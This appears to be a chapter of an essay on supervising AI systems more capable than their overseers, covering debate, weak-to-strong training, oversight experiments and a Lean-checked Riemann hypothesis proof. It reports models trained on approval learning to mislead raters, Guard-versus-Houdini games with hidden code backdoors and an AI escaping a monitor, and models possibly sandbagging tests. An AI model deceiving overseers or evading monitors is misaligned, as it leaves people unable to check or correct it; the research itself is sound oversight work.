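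Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what developers would need to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system that does research from sabotaging its company's work. The system must have learned to debate well, and debating well must imply being mostly honest. The system must also stay honest once in use, and the company must be able to tolerate occasional errors. The theorems mainly support the link between winning debates and being honest.

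### When checking is the harder job

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that people expect checking to be easy because they think of problems in NP, which by definition have answers that are easy to check. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the counterexample of computer programs that eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Turing proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will stop, so checking a program that somebody else wrote may be impossible.

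Critics reply that a supervisor can ask for a program that obviously stops, or for a proof that it stops, and reject anything else. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but very hard to recognise one from the product alone. If whoever made the number also supplies the primes, checking is easy.

This answers the counterexample only for work that can come with such evidence. Suppose a company hires a contractor to write part of an app. The company can test whether the code does what it asked for, but to be sure there is no security hole, it would have to consider everything an attacker might try. A dishonest contractor needs to hide only one hole. The claim that the code has no hole is the kind of "no" answer that NP does not cover.

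Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, suggests using a second AI system here. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that if a model points out a possible bug, checking it is much easier than finding it would have been. Sceptics answer that a supervisor who confirms one bug after another still can't know whether any remain. They add that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even when shown them, we would rarely hear of examples.

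Leike's point seems right for most flaws that programmers meet today, and it refutes the claim that people can never check work they couldn't have done. But the sceptics are right that the supervisor also needs some assurance that the search for flaws was thorough. She can't get that assurance when an argument is obfuscated, because the second system may detect that a flaw exists without being able to show it to her.

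### What the judge has to get right

All the debate theorems rely on a judge who gives reliable answers about small steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Real judges make mistakes, and a high average accuracy may not be enough. A judge who would be right on 99.9 per cent of the steps in the million-step calculation would still be wrong on about 1,000 of them. If Alice knows the judge's weaknesses, she can put her mistake in one of those steps. Bob will correctly lead the debate to that step, but the judge will rule for Alice.

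Irving and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of human judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may also have to judge a step that uses concepts they don't know. A debate over a proof thousands of pages long, for example, might end with an inference about "functors" and "adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these words might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, just as anyone can see that if all glorps are blims and this is a glorp, then it is a blim. But Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could hide a flaw from such a judge, and that much expert reasoning can't be reduced to such simple forms at all. They leave open whether people judge well enough, and think experiments should settle it.

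The question must also be precise enough to have a right answer. "Will this bridge carry 40 tonnes?" is, but "Is this a good plan for the city?" may not be until people agree on what they want from the plan. Careful judges can disagree even about technical matters, and the 2023 protocol allows for this by using probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out, saying its methods are clearly flawed. She predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the judges put the question to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to her figure. The test measures how well she predicts human opinion, so if most raters share a mistaken idea of what counts as a sound study, she can win by predicting their mistake.

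## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger systems

The theory of debate assumes a judge who rules correctly on small steps. To test how well real judges do, researchers need a system more capable than its judge, and they need to know the right answers to mark the judge's decisions. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed using tasks that human specialists could do but lay people and the AI systems of the time could not. The specialists supply the answers, and the lay people act as supervisors.

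In one trial, people answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it, so they could evidently tell some of its good answers from its bad ones. But nobody had trained the model to win the participants' approval or told it to mislead them.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Developers often train chatbots to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If a chatbot knows more than its raters, some of those ratings will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model in place of the human raters. They had the weak model label a set of examples, then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

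They measured success by the share of the gap in performance that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when researchers train it on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90, and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it.

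The student models consistently did better than the weaker models that taught them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model four years older. It came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the teacher's. It probably did better than its teacher because it already knew how to do the tasks and used the teacher's labels mainly to identify which task to do. Students recovered much less of the gap between their teacher's performance and their own full ability when they had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to real supervision.

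*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, attributes the method's limits to the quality of the weak model and to excessive training, which makes the strong model copy the weak model's mistakes. Human supervisors may be more likely than a small model to pass on their mistakes, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing could easily learn to predict what people wrongly believe. It would then match their labels better by repeating their errors.

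Even where weak-to-strong training works, it doesn't give the supervisor a way to check the student's answers. Burns and colleagues knew that the student had outperformed its teacher because they had the correct labels. A supervisor without those labels could tell when the student disagreed with her, but not which disagreements were improvements.

### Debates in front of a weaker judge

Debate is meant to help a judge evaluate individual answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two language models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Without a debate, human judges chose the right answer 60 per cent of the time and weaker language models 48 per cent. Debate raised these figures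 to 88 and 76 per cent. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which fits the idea that a true position is easier to defend.

These judges lacked information, though, not ability. Any of the human judges could have understood the story, and a genuine quotation often settles a question about it. A person supervising a superior mind might have the whole text and still be unable to follow it.

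*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested both situations, using weaker language models as judges. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, logic and images, as well as questions about a hidden text. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned the right or wrong answer to defend. But they did clearly better with debate than judges who answered alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On the other tasks, that comparison gave mixed results. The evidence for debate in 2024 was therefore weakest where the judge's disadvantage most resembled the one in premise 3.

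More recent work is somewhat more favourable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and must give the answer a score that developers could use in training. As the title indicates, a critic's arguments helped the weaker judge score the answers.

Most of these studies use a language model in place of a human judge, because models are cheap and available at many levels of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this substitution. The researchers accounted for what each judge believed before the debate, to avoid crediting debate with knowledge the judge already had. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a difference that chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time if debate had no effect. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2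 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this could be due to chance.

The human result favours debate, but the judges were still wrong in more than two cases out of five. The researchers also say that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but their statistical test gave a *p*-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect. Judges who ended a debate very confident were more often right. If that holds up, a supervisor could act on her confident verdicts and send the others for further review.

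### When people approve wrong answers

In other experiments, people made mistakes even when they were confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied what happens when developers train a model on human approval and nothing else goes wrong. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether the model's answer to a reading question, or a computer program it wrote, was correct. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared how accurately people judged the model's work before and after the training.

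After training, the model convinced people more often but did not get more answers right. The proportion of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read than before training and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

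Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Training on approval gives a wrong answer that fools the rater the same reward as a correct one, and on hard tasks fooling the rater may be easier than answering correctly. A system can therefore become harder to check without getting better at its work. The experiment used the models of its day and gave people little time. With a few hours, they would presumably have caught many of the mistakes, but real supervisors are often in a hurry too.

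The problem persists with newer systems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent sometimes did the work correctly, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded what people did and where they looked. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others had evidence of it in front of them but misread it.

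*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models tried to persuade people of true and false claims. When people were unsure of their initial answer, the models were as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. They were less persuasive when arguing for a falsehood only if the person was already confident of the truth. This was rare, because people gave only 21 per cent of their initial answers with at least 90 per cent confidence, and 45 per cent of those were wrong.

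This finding counts against the idea that the truth has a natural advantage with human judges. Debate doesn't require the truth to have that advantage when a judge talks to a single AI, because the second debater is meant to expose the first one's falsehoods. But the finding suggests that a supervisor who can't judge a question herself should not rely on a one-sided explanation from the system she is supervising.

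How the AI helps also matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that assistance can lead people to repeat the model's errors, in which case their approval adds nothing. It cites another 2026 study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Asking people for their own judgement first might also help. Supervisors cannot safely check only the answers in which the model has low confidence, because they would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

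### Supervision as a game between rated players

The experiments so far compare one or two pairings of judge and system, but for the argument about a superior mind, we would like to know how supervision changes as the system pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating supervision as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. In each game, they played 14 language models against one another in both roles.

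Each model receives one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and the difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, as in chess. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a player is hopeless. Above it, skill rises roughly linearly with ability. Beyond some higher level, further ability makes no difference because the player has already mastered the game.

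The researchers tested this idea on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because they can bring the total to 21 whatever the opponent adds. By the same reasoning, 1, 6 and 11 are also safe totals. The researchers had models write programs to play the game and found, as expected, that once a model had discovered this strategy, being more capable gave it no further advantage.

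They then studied four games that resemble supervision more closely.

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and voting. The villagers are the Guards.
- In debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, who can't see the source text, is the Guard.
- In the backdoor game, the Houdini alters a working Python program so that it passes its normal tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input. The Guard reads the program and says whether it looks suspicious.
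- In the wargame, the Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the monitor that tries to stop it. A third model narrates what happens and decides who wins.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. The wargame results were similar. In Mafia, both sides improved with ability, but the villagers improved faster. The backdoor game was the worst for supervision, because general ability helped the Houdinis much more than the Guards.

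The results of the backdoor game are less alarming in detail. The stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. However, the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can be spread over many files, and people would often have found them obvious.

### What a chain of supervisors adds

A supervisor who is not capable enough to supervise a system directly might still supervise one slightly more capable than herself. If that goes well, this intermediate system can supervise a more capable one, and so on up to the original system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

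Suppose, for example, that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and that between equally capable models the Guard has a 600-point advantage because the game favours supervisors. A Houdini 800 points more capable than the Guard is 200 points ahead in the game, so the Guard wins 24 per cent of the time. If three intermediate models split this gap into four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead in its own game and wins ten times out of eleven. The whole chain succeeds with probability (10/11)<sup>4</sup>, or about 68 per cent. A fifth step would not raise this probability, because the extra chance of failure would cancel out the benefit of smaller steps.

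If the game favours neither side when the players are equal, a single Guard facing an 800-point gap wins about 1 per cent of the time. In a chain of four, each Guard wins 24 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 0.3 per cent of the time. Chaining can therefore increase an advantage that supervisors already have, but it can't create one. Whether they have one depends on the game, which suggests that developers should look for forms of supervision that are easy for the supervisor and hard to evade.

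Engels and colleagues applied this reasoning to their four games, choosing the best number of links for each. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first supervisor, which means people would prefer the system's answers to the supervisor's about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Effect of a more capable Guard | Effect of a more capable Houdini | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
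|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard does better | Little change | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard does better | Houdini does better, but gains less | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Guard does slightly better | Houdini does much better | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Guard does better | Little change | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate in the table, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas a random player would almost never win the other games. None of the four estimates is high enough to justify trusting the supervision, and Engels and colleagues find that the chance of success generally falls further as the gap between supervisor and system grows. Even a much higher success rate might not be enough if people had to repeat the process with every new generation of systems. If each round carried a 1 per cent risk of permanent failure, the chance of avoiding failure would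 fall to one half after 69 rounds.

The figures are less precise than their decimal places make them look. The 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap the researchers could observe was 274 points, and they got the estimates for 400 points by extending the fitted lines. In the backdoor game, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the low estimate there depends heavily on this extrapolation. The calculation also treats the links of a chain as independent, although a flaw that escapes one Guard may make the next one less reliable. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to misbehave. A system with its own reasons to deceive might do so more skilfully, or might try less hard in a test.

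### When the experts disagree

In the backdoor game, the researchers know which programs contain a backdoor. Many of the decisions people would most like help with, such as which research to pursue, have no known answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such decision, the choice between proposals for AI safety research. A model that chose well could take over part of the work of supervising AI research.

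Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. On first reading, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgements that a researcher had discussed with a colleague and then made with strong confidence.

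For the final test, they also dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points. They estimate that another researcher would match the recorded preference on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60 per cent, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did badly on the other 18, apparently because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

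The models that scored near chance at predicting the experts' preferences included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a score can easily be ten points too high or too low, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

It is tempting to conclude that the models have poor judgement, but the test measures agreement with experts and not whether the experts are right. Suppose each of two researchers picks the better proposal with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

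a² + (1 − a)²

For this to equal 0.53, *a* must be about 0.62. A perfect judge would then match a researcher's first impression only 62 per cent of the time, and would look hardly better than Fable 5. On the filtered pairs, agreement of 77 per cent gives an *a* of about 0.87, which makes it easier to tell a good judge from a bad one. But if the researchers share a mistaken idea, they will agree more often and a perfect judge will score lower. Beyond a certain point, a model's score would fall as its judgement improved on the experts'.

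Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second look can correct. In 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future systems, and in 21 per cent they weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Experiments might eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but they can't settle how much weight novelty deserves. A supervisor has to decide that before she can call a system's choice mistaken.

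A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE* that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that Fable 5 did little thinking and could not search the web. With more time, the researchers might agree more. If they still disagree, combining their opinions into one "correct" label hides the disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied AI judges of software-engineering text and found that one apparent lead over human raters was no longer significant after a fairer comparison with people judging the same contested items. It recommends reporting such items separately and keeping them for human review. This is sensible, but when experts are split on an item, human reviewers also have no established correct answer to check their judgments against.

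The results look very different when outcomes can show who was right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight AI research problems with measurable outcomes, so the results could show whether a model's choices were good without anyone having to agree with them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half as much computing for its experiments.

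### Testing supervision without an answer key

All these experiments are limited because the researchers need an answer they trust to score the judge, so the stronger system is never beyond everyone's ability to check. They create the gap between judge and system artificially, by hiding the story from the judge, shortening her time, or replacing her with a weaker model. A superior mind would be ahead of the researchers too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that people need these methods for tasks they struggle to evaluate, which makes it hard to verify that the methods have worked.

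Researchers can partly get round this by planting the mistakes themselves. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compare two versions of a research design, one of which contains a single deliberate flaw, so the researchers know the right answer even if they could not have judged the whole design from scratch. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two versions affected their choices. They also favoured designs that were specific and followed convention, even when those features contained the flaw. *Tampered ML* describes its accuracy figures as optimistic because real proposals may have several weaknesses at once and don't come with a sound version for comparison. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought of, so a judge who finds them all may still miss other kinds.

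Researchers could also ask a supervisor for a judgement now and check it against the outcome later. For example, she could say which of two drugs will work better before a trial compares them. This would test supervision on questions that nobody could answer at the time. It works for experiments and forecasts with early results, but not for a plan whose harm would appear only after decades or could not be undone.

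Supervisors who don't know the correct answers might also compare several AI judges. If one judge errs on 10 per cent of claims and another on 20 per cent, both are wrong on at most 10 per cent, and on only 2 per cent if their errors are independent. Earlier work found that models' errors overlap substantially, and more so as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used 15 models and five sets of questions to examine how much shared error researchers can detect without knowing the answers. The study also used the models' internal activity instead of their answers, but the resulting errors overlapped at least as much and were harder to detect. Agreement between two capable models therefore gives a supervisor less assurance than it would if their errors were independent.

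The main defence of the experiments is that researchers can extrapolate from them. They can measure how a judge performs against systems slightly ahead of her, then further ahead, and project the trend to gaps they can't yet observe. Engels and colleagues recommend that developers do this with their own methods. Researchers could also test the projections by fitting the trend to small gaps and checking whether it predicts the results at larger ones. Engineers reason this way about bridges and aircraft, and without such a method there would be no evidence about supervising a more capable system until one existed.

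If judges already accept wrong answers from systems slightly more capable than they are, we have good reason to expect trouble at larger gaps. It is harder to extrapolate from a good result, partly because of how the gap is measured. A model's Chatbot Arena rating depends on people recognising the better answer. If two systems were both far more capable than the voters, the votes would reflect which one people liked more, and the difference in ratings would no longer measure the gap in capability.

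The three stages that Engels and colleagues describe raise a more basic difficulty. A player below the minimum ability for a game is hopeless at it, and a line fitted to players above that minimum does not show where it is. Every question in these experiments was one that some person could mark, so at least some people were above the minimum for it. If a superior mind's work relied on concepts that no person had, everyone might fall below the minimum at once, and good results from easier questions would not have predicted this.

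## The 2026 Riemann hypothesis proof, checked before it was understood

In the experiments on weaker judges, researchers had to know the right answers in advance. In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof mechanically, so people can sometimes establish a result that nobody knew beforehand and nobody yet understands. The clearest case so far began on 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. No paper accompanied it, and Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved.

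The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the numbers at which its value is 0. They include the negative even numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given number. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of that number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the standard estimate is too high by only about 38,000.

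### What the computers checked

A Lean proof spells out every definition and inference according to strict rules. A small program called the kernel checks the inferences one at a time and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule. It works the same way whatever the theorem is about.

People can still misread what a successful check means. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By 21 November, volunteers had answered all four. They announced their "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

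1. They confirmed that the formal statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
2. They compiled the code. Dozens of people ran all the files through Lean without an error.
3. They confirmed that the code proved that statement and not another one. A programmer could define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove that. To rule this out, volunteers put the real statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
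4. They looked for errors in Lean itself. They exported the raw proof and ran it through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

They also had to look for hidden assumptions, since anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by declaring it an axiom. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026) had Lean list every axiom behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones.

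No checker found an error, but a few runs ended without a result. One checker reached its default time limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two others could not process one kind of definition in the proof, but a newer version of one of them accepted all of it.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would be worrying if Sutherland had not published the exported proof, which anyone with a large enough computer can run through a checker without using Claude.

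### What a person still has to read

No machine can check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to read it and decide. Fortunately it is short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through about twenty lines, which cover the hypothesis and its generalisation to "L-functions", relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. The part about the zeta function comes to this:

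Take any complex number *s* other than 1 and the negative even numbers. If ζ(*s*) = 0, then *s* has real part ½.

The condition that *s* is not 1 shows how easily a statement can go wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit near that point. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As a result, Mathlib's zeta function has a meaningless value at 1, about −0.977. If this value had been 0, then without the condition, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The formal version that the mathematician David Loeffler first announced lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger.

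A mistake that makes the statement false does limited harm, because nobody can prove a false statement, but one that makes it too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone had written that every zero with real part greater than 1 has real part ½. There are no such zeros, so the statement is true but implies nothing about the primes, and every checker would accept a proof of it.

In computer science, a specification is a precise statement of what an output must satisfy, and the specification problem is getting that statement to match what people want. There is little reason to worry about this for the zeta function, because people wrote the statement before the proof existed, in terms that mathematicians had used for more than a century. The statements about L-functions are newer and came from Alpöge's release.

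A specification can also be clear and still miss what people hoped for. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, lets an outside force push the fluid. The official wording of the million-dollar prize problem allows this, though a fluid with no outside force is the more natural case. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean could confirm that OpenAI had proved its theorem, but could not check whether people wanted that theorem or a different one.

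### From 17 million lines to 76,000

At ten lines a minute, a person working full-time would need about 14 years to read 17 million lines. Sutherland's fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the exported proof.

Early reports often gave the length of the written argument as more than 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement that he later said was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as finding "big number extremely hilarious" and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge guessed that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary.

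He was soon proved right, though simply deleting unused code achieved little. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes how volunteers tried to remove all the code that the final theorems did not depend on. They could cut only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest built the tools it needed, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked.

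On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, published a complete rewrite that he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in 127 hours at the same speed, or a little over three working weeks. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines and would take 500 hours. (Jay converts the compact edition into fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that calculation uses the joke figure. With 60,000 pages instead, the same method gives about 310.)

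The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one because it has a clearer structure and extensive notes. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter, if readers already know the concepts it uses. Removing repetition from the original must have helped a great deal, but Sernau evidently thought that past a certain point explanation helps readers more than further cuts.

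Claude took part in the rewriting, so the speed of the rewriting is little evidence of how quickly people could have shortened the proof by themselves. Nobody has to trust Claude's editing, because Rubinstein put the compact edition through the same kinds of check, and six checkers had accepted it by 26 November. The one small gap is that the two releases use different versions of Mathlib. The statements read the same in both, but Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that all the underlying definitions are equivalent.

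If AI can shorten proofs this much and computers can check the result, the first version of a superior mind's work may be much longer than what people eventually have to read. But nobody knows how far this shortening can go, or whether other arguments contain as much unnecessary material.

### How much people understood by December

People quickly worked out the proof's general plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) presents it as one hard estimate followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well.

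1. The estimate concerns a weighted count of the primes up to *x*, minus its expected size. It shows that over certain long stretches of numbers, suitable combinations of these differences never rise much above √*x*.
2. A zero with real part greater than ½ would eventually break this limit. If its real part were 0.6, for instance, it would cause swings that grow like *x*<sup>0.6</sup>, which for *x* = 10<sup>20</sup> is a hundred times √*x*. So no such zero exists.
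3. Apart from the negative even numbers, the zeros lie symmetrically about the line where the real part is ½. A zero on the left would need a partner on the right, and there are none on the right. All of them therefore lie on the line.

The hard part is proving the estimate, which the proof does with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. The chain has about √*x* links, or about a million when *x* = 10<sup>12</sup>.

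Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, and dated the second version 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate, but only reduces the estimate itself to thirteen further hypotheses, which it leaves unproved. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a shorter derivation, which also omits the proof of a crucial arithmetic bound. So in early December people could explain fairly well why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but much less well why the estimate is true.

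Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne, a number theorist.

On the day the proof was released, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked it and two other AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first because it came with a paper that people could read. A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force ranked second. Its strategy was broadly clear, but the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only as code. All three had Lean versions, so the ranking reflects how well people understood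 the results, not how certain they were.

It is not yet clear whether the proof is hard to understand because its ideas are new or because it is so long. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador used automatic text analysis to sort its steps into fields of mathematics. The steps fell into 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps joined two different fields, more than in any of the four other proofs he examined. He says mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search for chess moves. His method is rough, and he says he is not a mathematician.

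If he is right, the proof shows how people can check a very long argument made of concepts that some of them already have, but not what would happen with concepts that no human could form. The kernel would check such an argument just as well, but people could use the result only if they understood its conclusion.

### When the explanation and the proof differ

The kernel checks the code, but not the written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the explanation can fail to match the code. In one small test, they gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised this expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1.

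When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a valid proof that Lean accepted. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof, which the company had released as both a paper and Lean code. In one place, the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different methods to reach different bounds on the effect of pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. The theorem is true in any case, but the Lean check does not show that the paper's argument for it works.

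Mismatches between the code and the written argument arise because the AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and the code doesn't have to follow the argument. If the argument contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical texts. Like Turing's result about whether programs stop, this concerns the worst case. People can still compare particular passages, as they did here. In both cases, ChatGPT-6 described the mismatch in under four minutes.

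Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoids the problem because it has no written version. But people need written versions to understand it, and AI systems are helping to write them. If a guide misdescribed the proof, the hypothesis would still be true, but the guide's readers would be wrong about why. A supervisor who asks an AI system to explain its work faces the same risk. She may have excellent evidence that the work is correct and much weaker evidence that the explanation is.

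### Whether an unreadable proof counts

Mathematicians have argued before about a proof that was checked but not fully understood. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases, too many to check by hand, and had a computer check them. In 1994 William Thurston wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result was true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner verified the theorem with a proof assistant, which made it more certain but did not provide a simple reason why four colours are enough.

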